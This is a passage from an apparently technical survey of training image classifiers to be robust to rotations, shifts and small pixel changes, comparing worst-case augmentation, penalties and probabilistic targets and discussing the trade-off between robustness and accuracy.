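In the proof, the procedure is a game between the learner and the weights. In each round, the learner's weighted error is within ε/4 of the minimum that H allows for those weights. A weighted average of error rates can't exceed the largest of them, so this minimum is at most the lowest possible value of the largest error rate. The rule for changing the weights ensures that the learner's average weighted error over all rounds is within ε/4 of its average error under the single worst transformation. The final predictor is therefore within ε/2 of the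 best possible result on the training sample. The other ε/2 allows for the difference between the sample and the population.

With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2,540 rounds for 24 transformations and about 5,320 for 775, so the size of the family matters little. Accuracy matters much more, because halving ε to 0.05 raises the number of rounds for 24 transformations to about 10,170. Each round is a complete training run, so following the formula literally is impractical for large networks.

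A user who doesn't want random answers can take a majority vote of the classifiers instead. As with the majority vote over an orbit, this at most doubles the error under any transformation.

The procedure needs a finite family of transformations, and Montasser and colleagues use an example to argue that this is generally unavoidable for methods that learn about H only by running empirical risk minimisation. Suppose the only input is the number 5, labelled "−", and the transformations add 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. After training on any finite number of these shifts, the learner may return a threshold just above the largest number it has seen, with "−" below it and "+" above. That threshold fits the training set but mislabels the inputs produced by larger shifts.

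### Results on rotations and shifts

The measurements below are of image classifiers from 2017 to 2022. They are useful for comparing training methods but don't show how well current vision or vision-language models handle rotated images.

Engstrom and colleagues trained networks in several ways and then searched a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift for each test image. The wider training range allowed rotations of up to 40 degrees and slightly larger shifts, but the test range stayed at 30 degrees. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly at all 775 points.

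| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Random augmentation, wider range | 97.0% | 61.7% | 33.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst of 10, wider range | 97.9% | 71.2% | 50.2% |

On MNIST, random augmentation did almost as well as training on the worst of ten transformations. This fits the theory, since a network can classify nearly every digit correctly at every permitted angle, so training for average accuracy and training for worst-case accuracy lead to the same result. On ImageNet, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points over standard training, while training on the worst of ten raised it by 21.3 points.

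Training on the worst of ten transformed copies also gave higher accuracy than random augmentation on randomly transformed test images. The accuracies were 73.2% against 68.6% on ImageNet, and 92.4% against 90.9% on CIFAR-10. Random augmentation trains directly for this average, so the difference between an average and a maximum can't fully explain why worst-of-ten training does better. Training on difficult copies seems to have helped the networks learn more generally.

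Engstrom and colleagues also tried voting at test time, in which the program applies several small random rotations and shifts to the input, classifies each version and returns the most common answer. Voting combined with worst-of-ten training brought worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Without suitable training, voting could reduce accuracy. It lowered the standard MNIST network's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%, and the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

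### How much the penalty adds

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* repeated the test with a different network, ResNet-32, and the same grid size. It used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and averaged each result over five training runs. The penalty in the table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probabilities for the original and for the transformed copy. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then worst-case accuracy on the grid.

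| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% / 9.5% | 95.5% / 18.9% |
| Random augmentation | 89.9% / 58.3% | 94.0% / 82.6% |
| Originals, with a penalty on one random copy | 89.3% / 73.5% | 96.2% / 90.7% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.8% / 71.2% | 96.0% / 90.4% |
| Worst of 10, with a penalty | 90.4% / 77.5% | 96.1% / 92.7% |

The CIFAR-10 figures for random augmentation and worst-of-ten training are close to those of Engstrom and colleagues. Adding the penalty to worst-of-ten training cut the worst-case error on CIFAR-10 from 28.8% to 22.5%, a relative reduction of 22%. The relative reduction on SVHN was 24%. A squared-distance penalty did about as well, with worst-case errors of 22.9% on CIFAR-10 and 7.4% on SVHN.

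The method in the third row of the table may matter more in practice. The network learned the labels from the original images only, while the penalty pushed its outputs for each image and one randomly transformed copy together. This did slightly better on both datasets than worst-of-ten training without the penalty, and used a fraction of the computation. Random copies therefore seem to give much of the benefit of worst-case search, provided that training includes such a penalty.

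These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose λ using worst-case accuracy on the test set, while the networks without a penalty had no such setting to tune. But the penalised networks did better over a wide range of λ, so this choice is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

On CIFAR-10, training on both the original and the worst copy, without a penalty, raised ordinary accuracy from 91.8% to 93.4% but lowered worst-case accuracy from 71.2% to 68.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, worst-case accuracy was much lower throughout: 5.1% after standard training, 28.5% after random augmentation and 38.2% after training on the worst of ten copies.

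### Comparison with networks designed for rotation

Some networks have invariance or a related property built into their design. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* tested one built around quarter turns, mirror images and shifts. The network's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.9% after standard training and 71.6% when training included random rotations. Its design doesn't cover turns of 10 or 20 degrees, so the network had to learn those from data. The ordinary ResNet-32 trained with a penalty on one random copy reached 73.5%.

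The paper also tests learned canonicalisation, in which one network estimates how an image has been rotated and shifted and a second network classifies the corrected image. On CIFAR-10 this gave a worst-case accuracy of only 43% to 45%, because transforming an image twice loses part of the picture. A second version reached 83% to 84% by subtracting the estimate from the adversary's actual transformation and applying the remainder to the original image. A deployed system couldn't use this version because it receives only the transformed image.

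Wang and colleagues compared a ResNet34 with three specialised designs. They trained with rotations from 0 to 60 degrees clockwise and tested every 15 degrees around the full circle. Each table cell gives average accuracy over the nine angles within 60 degrees of upright, then over all 24 angles.

| Network | No added rotations | Two vertices with penalty | Worst case with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
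| ResNet34 | 45.4% / 31.2% | 66.5% / 48.1% | 71.1% / 52.8% |
| Group convolution | 38.5% / 26.7% | 72.2% / 54.4% | 73.8% / 55.0% |
| Spatial Transformer | 45.9% / 32.1% | 58.3% / 40.2% | 62.9% / 42.7% |
| Equivariant Transformer | 56.9% / 39.5% | 65.1% / 52.6% | 57.7% / 46.1% |

These figures are averages over angles, not worst-case accuracies. The ResNet34 with worst-case training classifies at most 71.1% of images correctly at all nine angles, and the actual share may be far lower.

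Wang and colleagues conclude that an ordinary network trained with worst-case augmentation and a penalty outperforms the specialised ones. This holds when the specialised networks get no added rotations, but with the same training the group-convolution network was still ahead, at 73.8% against 71.1%. Worst-case search was also not always the better choice, as the Equivariant Transformer did 7.4 points better near upright with the two vertices.

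### Does training on one family help with other changes?

The same table gives some evidence that worst-case training also helps at larger angles. Subtracting the nine angles near upright from the full circle leaves 15 angles more than 60 degrees from upright. The ResNet34's average accuracy on these was about 23% without added rotations and 42% with worst-case training, although it had never trained on turns that large.

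Training on shifts can also help with rotations. Random cropping, a standard part of training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, shifts the picture within the frame but doesn't rotate it. When Engstrom and colleagues trained models without it, worst-case accuracy under rotations alone fell from 45.0% to 34.2% on ImageNet and from 24.7% to 18.3% on CIFAR-10.

But a seemingly trivial change can undo some of the benefit. Rotating a square image leaves empty corners, which the program can fill with black or with a reflection of the image. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with one filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. Choosing between them at random for each training example largely solved the problem.

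To test changes less similar to the training family, Wang and colleagues trained on their texture transformations and tested on four versions of a nine-category ImageNet task. One gave more weight to images with unusual textures. Another used ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that most ImageNet networks misclassify, and a third used ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. ReBias, a technique designed to reduce reliance on texture, was the strongest competing method on most of these tests.

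| Training | Standard test | Unusual textures | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8% | 88.8% | 24.9% | 41.1% |
| ReBias | 91.9% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 41.8% |
| Two vertices with penalty | 92.2% | 91.2% | 28.0% | 42.5% |
| Worst case with penalty | 92.8% | 91.6% | 28.8% | 43.2% |

Worst-case training improved on standard training in every column, but only by 2.0 to 3.9 points. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, the network still got most images wrong. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences between methods may not be reliable.

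How much robustness carries over between rotations and small pixel changes depends on which one the model was trained against and how it was trained. Training against pixel changes gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of attack lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with small pixel changes. Of the methods it compared, random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes gave the lowest ordinary error, and networks trained this way were also among the most resistant to the attack. Adding images from a generative network hardly changed ordinary error but gave the lowest risk under attack.

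## When does aiming at the worst case cost too much?

Suppose 10% of the digits in a dataset are 6s and 10% are 9s, and a half turn maps the 6s exactly onto the 9s and vice versa. Let A contain the identity and the half turn, and suppose the other digits are easy to read either way up. The table compares three classifiers that differ only on 6s and 9s.

| Answers on 6s and 9s | Error on upright digits | Error after a half turn | Worst-case risk |
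|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| "6" for both | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "9" for 6s, "6" for 9s | 20% | 0% | 20% |

No classifier can have a worst-case risk below 10%. If a classifier gives the same answer for a 6 and the 9 it turns into, that answer is wrong for at least one of them. If it gives different answers, the adversary can cause an error on both. A classifier can therefore reach 10% only by giving the same answer for both, which means misreading 10% of the upright digits.

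Minimising fixed-transformation risk has the same drawback. Every image of a 6 or a 9 has one label if it was originally upright and the other if it was produced by a half turn, so any answer is wrong in at least one of the two cases. The error rates on upright and turned images therefore add up to at least 20%. The larger rate is at least 10%, and it is exactly 10% only if both rates are 10%.

The inequality R(h) ≤ R_A(h) holds in every row, but the gap between the two sides is 20 points in the first row and zero in the second. Minimising the upper bound selects the second classifier, although the first has the lower ordinary risk. In general, if h_A minimises worst-case risk over H, then R(h_A) ≤ R_A(h_A), and so

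R(h_A) − (lowest R in H) ≤ (lowest R_A in H) − (lowest R in H).

The right side is an upper bound on the ordinary accuracy lost by aiming at the worst case. Here the bound is 10 points, and the actual loss is also 10 points.

The simplest remedy is to leave the half turn out of A. Another is to let the permitted transformations depend on the label, as Teo and colleagues did, so that the adversary may turn an 8 upside down but not a 6. Ordinary augmentation has the same problem. *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization* (2021) uses half turns to illustrate how augmentation can do harm when nobody knows which transformations suit the task.

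### The dispute over accuracy

If the transformations preserve labels and H contains an invariant classifier that never errs, the right side of the inequality is zero, and aiming at the worst case does not increase ordinary error. Researchers disagree about how well these conditions describe real problems.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can be inherent. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with high probability, for example 95%. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed around a small multiple of y. If there are 10,000 of these, each with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1, their average has the same sign as y about 99.9% of the time.

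An adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, while the strong feature hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against this adversary, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

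The reason is that an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1 can come from either class. The adversary can produce such inputs from 95% of the +1 examples, and they occur naturally in the 5% of −1 examples whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give the same answer in both cases. High ordinary accuracy requires answering −1, which is wrong for the attacked examples. This limit applies to any classifier, so more data can't remove it.

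This resembles the problem with 6s and 9s, because the attacked input looks like a natural example of the other class. A change of 0.06 is small for one feature, but over 10,000 features it adds up to a Euclidean distance of 6, which is the distance between the centres of the two classes' weak features.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* responds that small rotations and shifts are different. It proves that aiming at the worst case need not reduce ordinary accuracy, but the theorem doesn't cover the example of Tsipras and colleagues or the narrow stripes of Zhang and colleagues, because the perturbation sets overlap in both. The paper also proves that if every version of an image occurs in the natural data, a minimiser of the ordinary loss must be invariant, provided the loss has no ties. The house numbers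 in SVHN are photographed at many angles, which may explain why worst-of-ten training slightly raised ordinary accuracy there but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-10.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says that greater robustness to small pixel changes often still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. One explanation it cites, from Ilyas and colleagues, is that images contain features that predict the label well but can be disrupted by small changes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites a reply by Stutz and colleagues, who dispute that robustness and accuracy conflict by distinguishing altered images that still resemble natural data from those that don't.

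Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a general condition under which robustness reduces accuracy even with unlimited data. This happens when no nearly optimal predictor is smooth. Roughly, smoothness matters because a smooth predictor's output changes slowly with its input, so a small perturbation can't change it much.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, show that aiming at the worst case does little harm when the adversary is weak. Among all classifiers for two labels, they compare the one that minimises worst-case risk with the *Bayes classifier*, which minimises ordinary risk. If the adversary can move inputs by up to ε, the regions that the two classifiers assign to a label differ by a distance of at most a constant times √ε. If the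 Bayes boundary is smooth, the bound improves to a constant times ε. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)) for inputs with d coordinates. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that factor is about 0.96, while √ε is 0.1.

These bounds are on distance rather than error. Near the Bayes boundary, the two labels are almost equally likely, so moving the boundary a small distance t should raise ordinary error only by order t². The theorem assumes that the labels become distinguishable at a steady rate with distance from the boundary, and its constants depend on the distribution. It therefore doesn't contradict the result of Tsipras and colleagues, where the adversary can move inputs the whole distance between two classes.

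### What limited models and limited data add

Minimising worst-case risk can lower ordinary accuracy even when transformations preserve labels. Suppose H contains only two classifiers. One classifies every upright digit correctly but fails on every tilted one, and the other misclassifies 5% of digits at every angle. Minimising worst-case risk selects the second, which lowers ordinary accuracy by five percentage points. A richer class might contain a classifier that is correct on every digit at every angle.

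Morris and colleagues attribute this view to Nakkiran, who found a classification problem on which every linear classifier satisfies

(worst-case risk) + (ordinary risk)^γ ≥ 1

for some γ > 0. Nakkiran blamed the simplicity of the classifiers. Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers too, but that theorem covers all classifiers, so a richer class wouldn't avoid it.

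When data is limited, aiming at the worst case can increase ordinary error even if the labels are correct and the model is suitable. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies this for models that fit their training data exactly with the smallest possible coefficients. For example, suppose the true rule is y = x₁ − x₂, and a third feature x₃ is irrelevant. If the only training example is (1, 0, 0) with label 1, the smallest coefficients that fit it give the prediction x₁.

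If we add the altered example (2, 1, 1), whose correct label is also 1, the smallest coefficients that fit both examples give x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2. The coefficient of x₂ is now closer to its true value, but the model wrongly uses x₃. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and x₂ and x₃ have variances 1 and 9, the mean squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to 2.5. Enough varied examples would determine all three coefficients and remove the error. Unlabelled inputs could also help, because they would show how much x₃ varies.

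Wang and colleagues measured a drop in ordinary accuracy for families of transformations that mostly preserve labels. The table gives this accuracy with no augmentation and with augmentation by one extreme transformation.

| Family | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 99.2% → 99.2% | 88.5% → 86.3% |
| Rotation | 99.2% → 99.0% | 88.5% → 81.1% |
| Contrast | 99.2% → 98.9% | 88.5% → 85.2% |

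A horse rotated by 60 degrees is still a horse, so the 7.4-point loss in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the limits of the network, its training and its data. Robust accuracy under rotation more than tripled. The loss also depends on the method. With the cosine penalty, ordinary accuracy under the contrast family was 89.6%, slightly higher than the unaugmented network's, though the difference was within the variation between runs.

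However, a shortage of data can't explain every loss of ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues used samples of different sizes to train networks against small pixel changes. With few examples, this adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST. As the sample grew, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. If lack of data were the only cause, more data should have reduced the loss.

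Fitting the training data exactly may be part of the problem. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that methods that do this can't reach the best possible robustness in a broad class of regression problems. More training data can even make these methods less robust. The result is about regression, so it is only indirect evidence for this explanation in classifiers.

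### Ignoring a small share of transformations

One can also reduce the cost by weakening the target. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an input as an error only if more than a fraction ρ of the transformations cause a mistake. For a chosen probability distribution μ over A, their target is

E[ 1[ P(h(a(x)) ≠ y) > ρ ] ],

where the inner probability is over a drawn from μ. With the grid of 775 rotations and shifts, equal weights and ρ = 1%, an image counts as an error only if at least eight combinations fool the classifier. For the classifier that errs on 1% of a circle, worst-case risk under rotation is 100%, but this target is zero.

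Robey and colleagues train for it by minimising the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of transformations, an upper bound that gradient methods can handle. They estimate this average from random draws, so they don't need a gradient search for the most harmful input.

In high dimensions, random changes to an input do far less harm than changes chosen by an adversary. Robey and colleagues analyse two normally distributed classes and an adversary who can move inputs by up to ε. With 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image, 99% of random moves within a ball of radius ε go less than about 4.2% of ε in the most harmful direction. For any fixed ρ above 0 and up to 1/2, the lowest value of their objective among linear classifiers therefore approaches the lowest ordinary risk as the number of dimensions grows, but a gap remains at ρ = 0.

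That gap can exist without any loss of ordinary accuracy. If the two classes are equally common and ε is smaller than the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them, the formulas give the same classifier for the ordinary, probabilistic and worst-case targets, though its worst-case error remains high.

The weaker target can also need fewer examples. Robey and colleagues prove that, for any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a hypothesis class for which the strict target needs on the order of log(1/ρ₀) examples, while their target needs only a constant number for ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, as ordinary learning does. Robey returns to this comparison in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). The theorem establishes this advantage only for some classes, and the 2026 bounds for improper learners narrow the possible advantage.

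The experiments show what is lost by aiming at the weaker target. Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The last column gives the share of images that each network classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Under 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
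| Adversarial, with gradient search | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Probabilistic training kept nearly all the ordinary accuracy and gave the best result under random changes, but it was no better than standard training against an adversary.

### Intermediate norms and learned distributions

The cut-off at ρ treats an input as either safe or unsafe. Rice and colleagues proposed a gradual alternative in 2021, which Robey and colleagues write as

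E[ (mean over a of lossᵠ)^(1/q) ],

where q is at least 1 and the mean is over a drawn from μ. At q = 1, this is average transformation risk. As q grows, it approaches the worst case, except that it ignores any set of transformations with probability zero. With 0-1 loss, an input that a fraction f of transformations can spoil contributes f^(1/q). The table compares its contribution under four targets.

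| Share of transformations causing an error | Average | Norm with q = 10 | Probabilistic, ρ = 1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.59 | 0 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |

The norm still penalises rare errors, but it is hard to compute during training, and the value of q has no simple meaning for users. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the norm-based method was 85.1% accurate on unaltered images but only 3.2% accurate under attack. This is weak evidence about how well the norm could work, because they were testing a competitor to their own method.

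Both targets depend on the choice of μ. *Transformed risk minimisation*, the method proposed in *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization*, learns this distribution together with the classifier. In the notation used here, its basic objective is

minimise over h in H and μ in a permitted set: E[ 1[h(a(x)) ≠ y] ], with a drawn from μ.

For the 6s and 9s, this lets training give the half turn a probability of zero. The aim is to improve performance when training data are scarce, without having to know the right augmentation in advance.

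The objective does not protect against transformations that μ leaves out, and it does not bound ordinary risk. If μ may be any distribution over A, the objective's lowest value for a given classifier is the error under the easiest transformation, which can be lower than the error on unaltered inputs. In the third row of the first table, for example, putting all the probability on the half turn gives an error of zero, although the classifier misclassifies every upright 6 and 9.

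### Covering many transformations, or measuring regret

Montasser and colleagues study two alternatives to fixed-transformation risk. Their first example has three classifiers and three transformations:

| Classifier | Error under a₁ | Error under a₂ | Error under a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| h₂ | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| h₃ | 49% | 49% | 49% |

All three classifiers have a fixed-transformation risk of 49%, so minimising that risk may return h₃. If h₃ erred 48% of the time under every transformation, it would be the unique minimiser. Yet h₁ is almost always right under two of the transformations and hardly worse than h₃ under the third.

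The *coverage target* instead looks for a classifier with low error under as many transformations as possible:

maximise over h in H: Σₐ 1[r(a) ≤ ε].

With ε = 1%, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, so it selects h₁. In practice the learner uses training error in place of r(a). Montasser and colleagues prove that if some member of H has an error of at most ε/3 under k transformations, then with enough examples the learner's choice has an error of at most 3ε under at least k transformations. For ε = 3%, the limit is 1% for the member of H and 9% for the learner's choice.

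This target doesn't usefully limit the error under the transformations left uncovered, which may include the identity. With the 6s and 9s, the correct classifier covers the identity and the classifier that swaps the labels covers the half turn, so they tie. Montasser and colleagues also allow the transformations to be weighted, and giving the identity more weight breaks the tie in favour of the correct classifier.

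Their second alternative, *worst-case regret*, comes from Agarwal and Zhang (2022). It compares the error under each transformation with the lowest error that any member of H could achieve there:

minimise over h in H: max over a in A of [ r(a) − (lowest error in H under a) ].

In the second example, one transformation is hard for both classifiers:

| Classifier | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Largest error | Largest regret |
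|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The largest errors are equal, but h₁ has zero regret because it is the best available choice under every transformation. Under a₄, h₁ still gets half of its answers wrong, so low regret doesn't guarantee low error. A user who needs a fixed error limit can't rely on low regret.

Minimising worst-case regret also does not fix the problem with 6s and 9s. One classifier makes no errors on upright digits and another makes none after a half turn, so the lowest possible error for each transformation is zero. Regret therefore equals error, and every classifier that minimises worst-case regret still misclassifies 10% of upright digits.

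### When an adversary chooses

None of these weaker targets limits the success of an adversary who can pick a different transformation for each input, because the adversary needs only one that works. If 1% of the permitted transformations cause a classifier to misclassify an input, an adversary who tests them at random has about a 95% chance of finding one within 300 attempts.

In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, a standard linear method that minimises ordinary expected loss reaches more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives 95% on both, which lowers ordinary accuracy by a few points but makes the classifier usable under attack.

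Averages can also hide weaknesses when the type of attack is uncertain, because an attacker who can choose the type will use the one that lowers accuracy most. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, against several measures of how far an input may move. Accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across these measures than under the usual limit on the change to each pixel, and 23.5 points lower under the worst measure.

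Whether aiming at the worst case is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. In the CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues, adversarial training adds about 9.4 percentage points of error on unaltered images compared with probabilistic training, but removes about 46.4 points under attack. If all mistakes are equally harmful, adversarial training does less total harm once more than about 17% of inputs are under attack. If a mistake caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold is about 2%.
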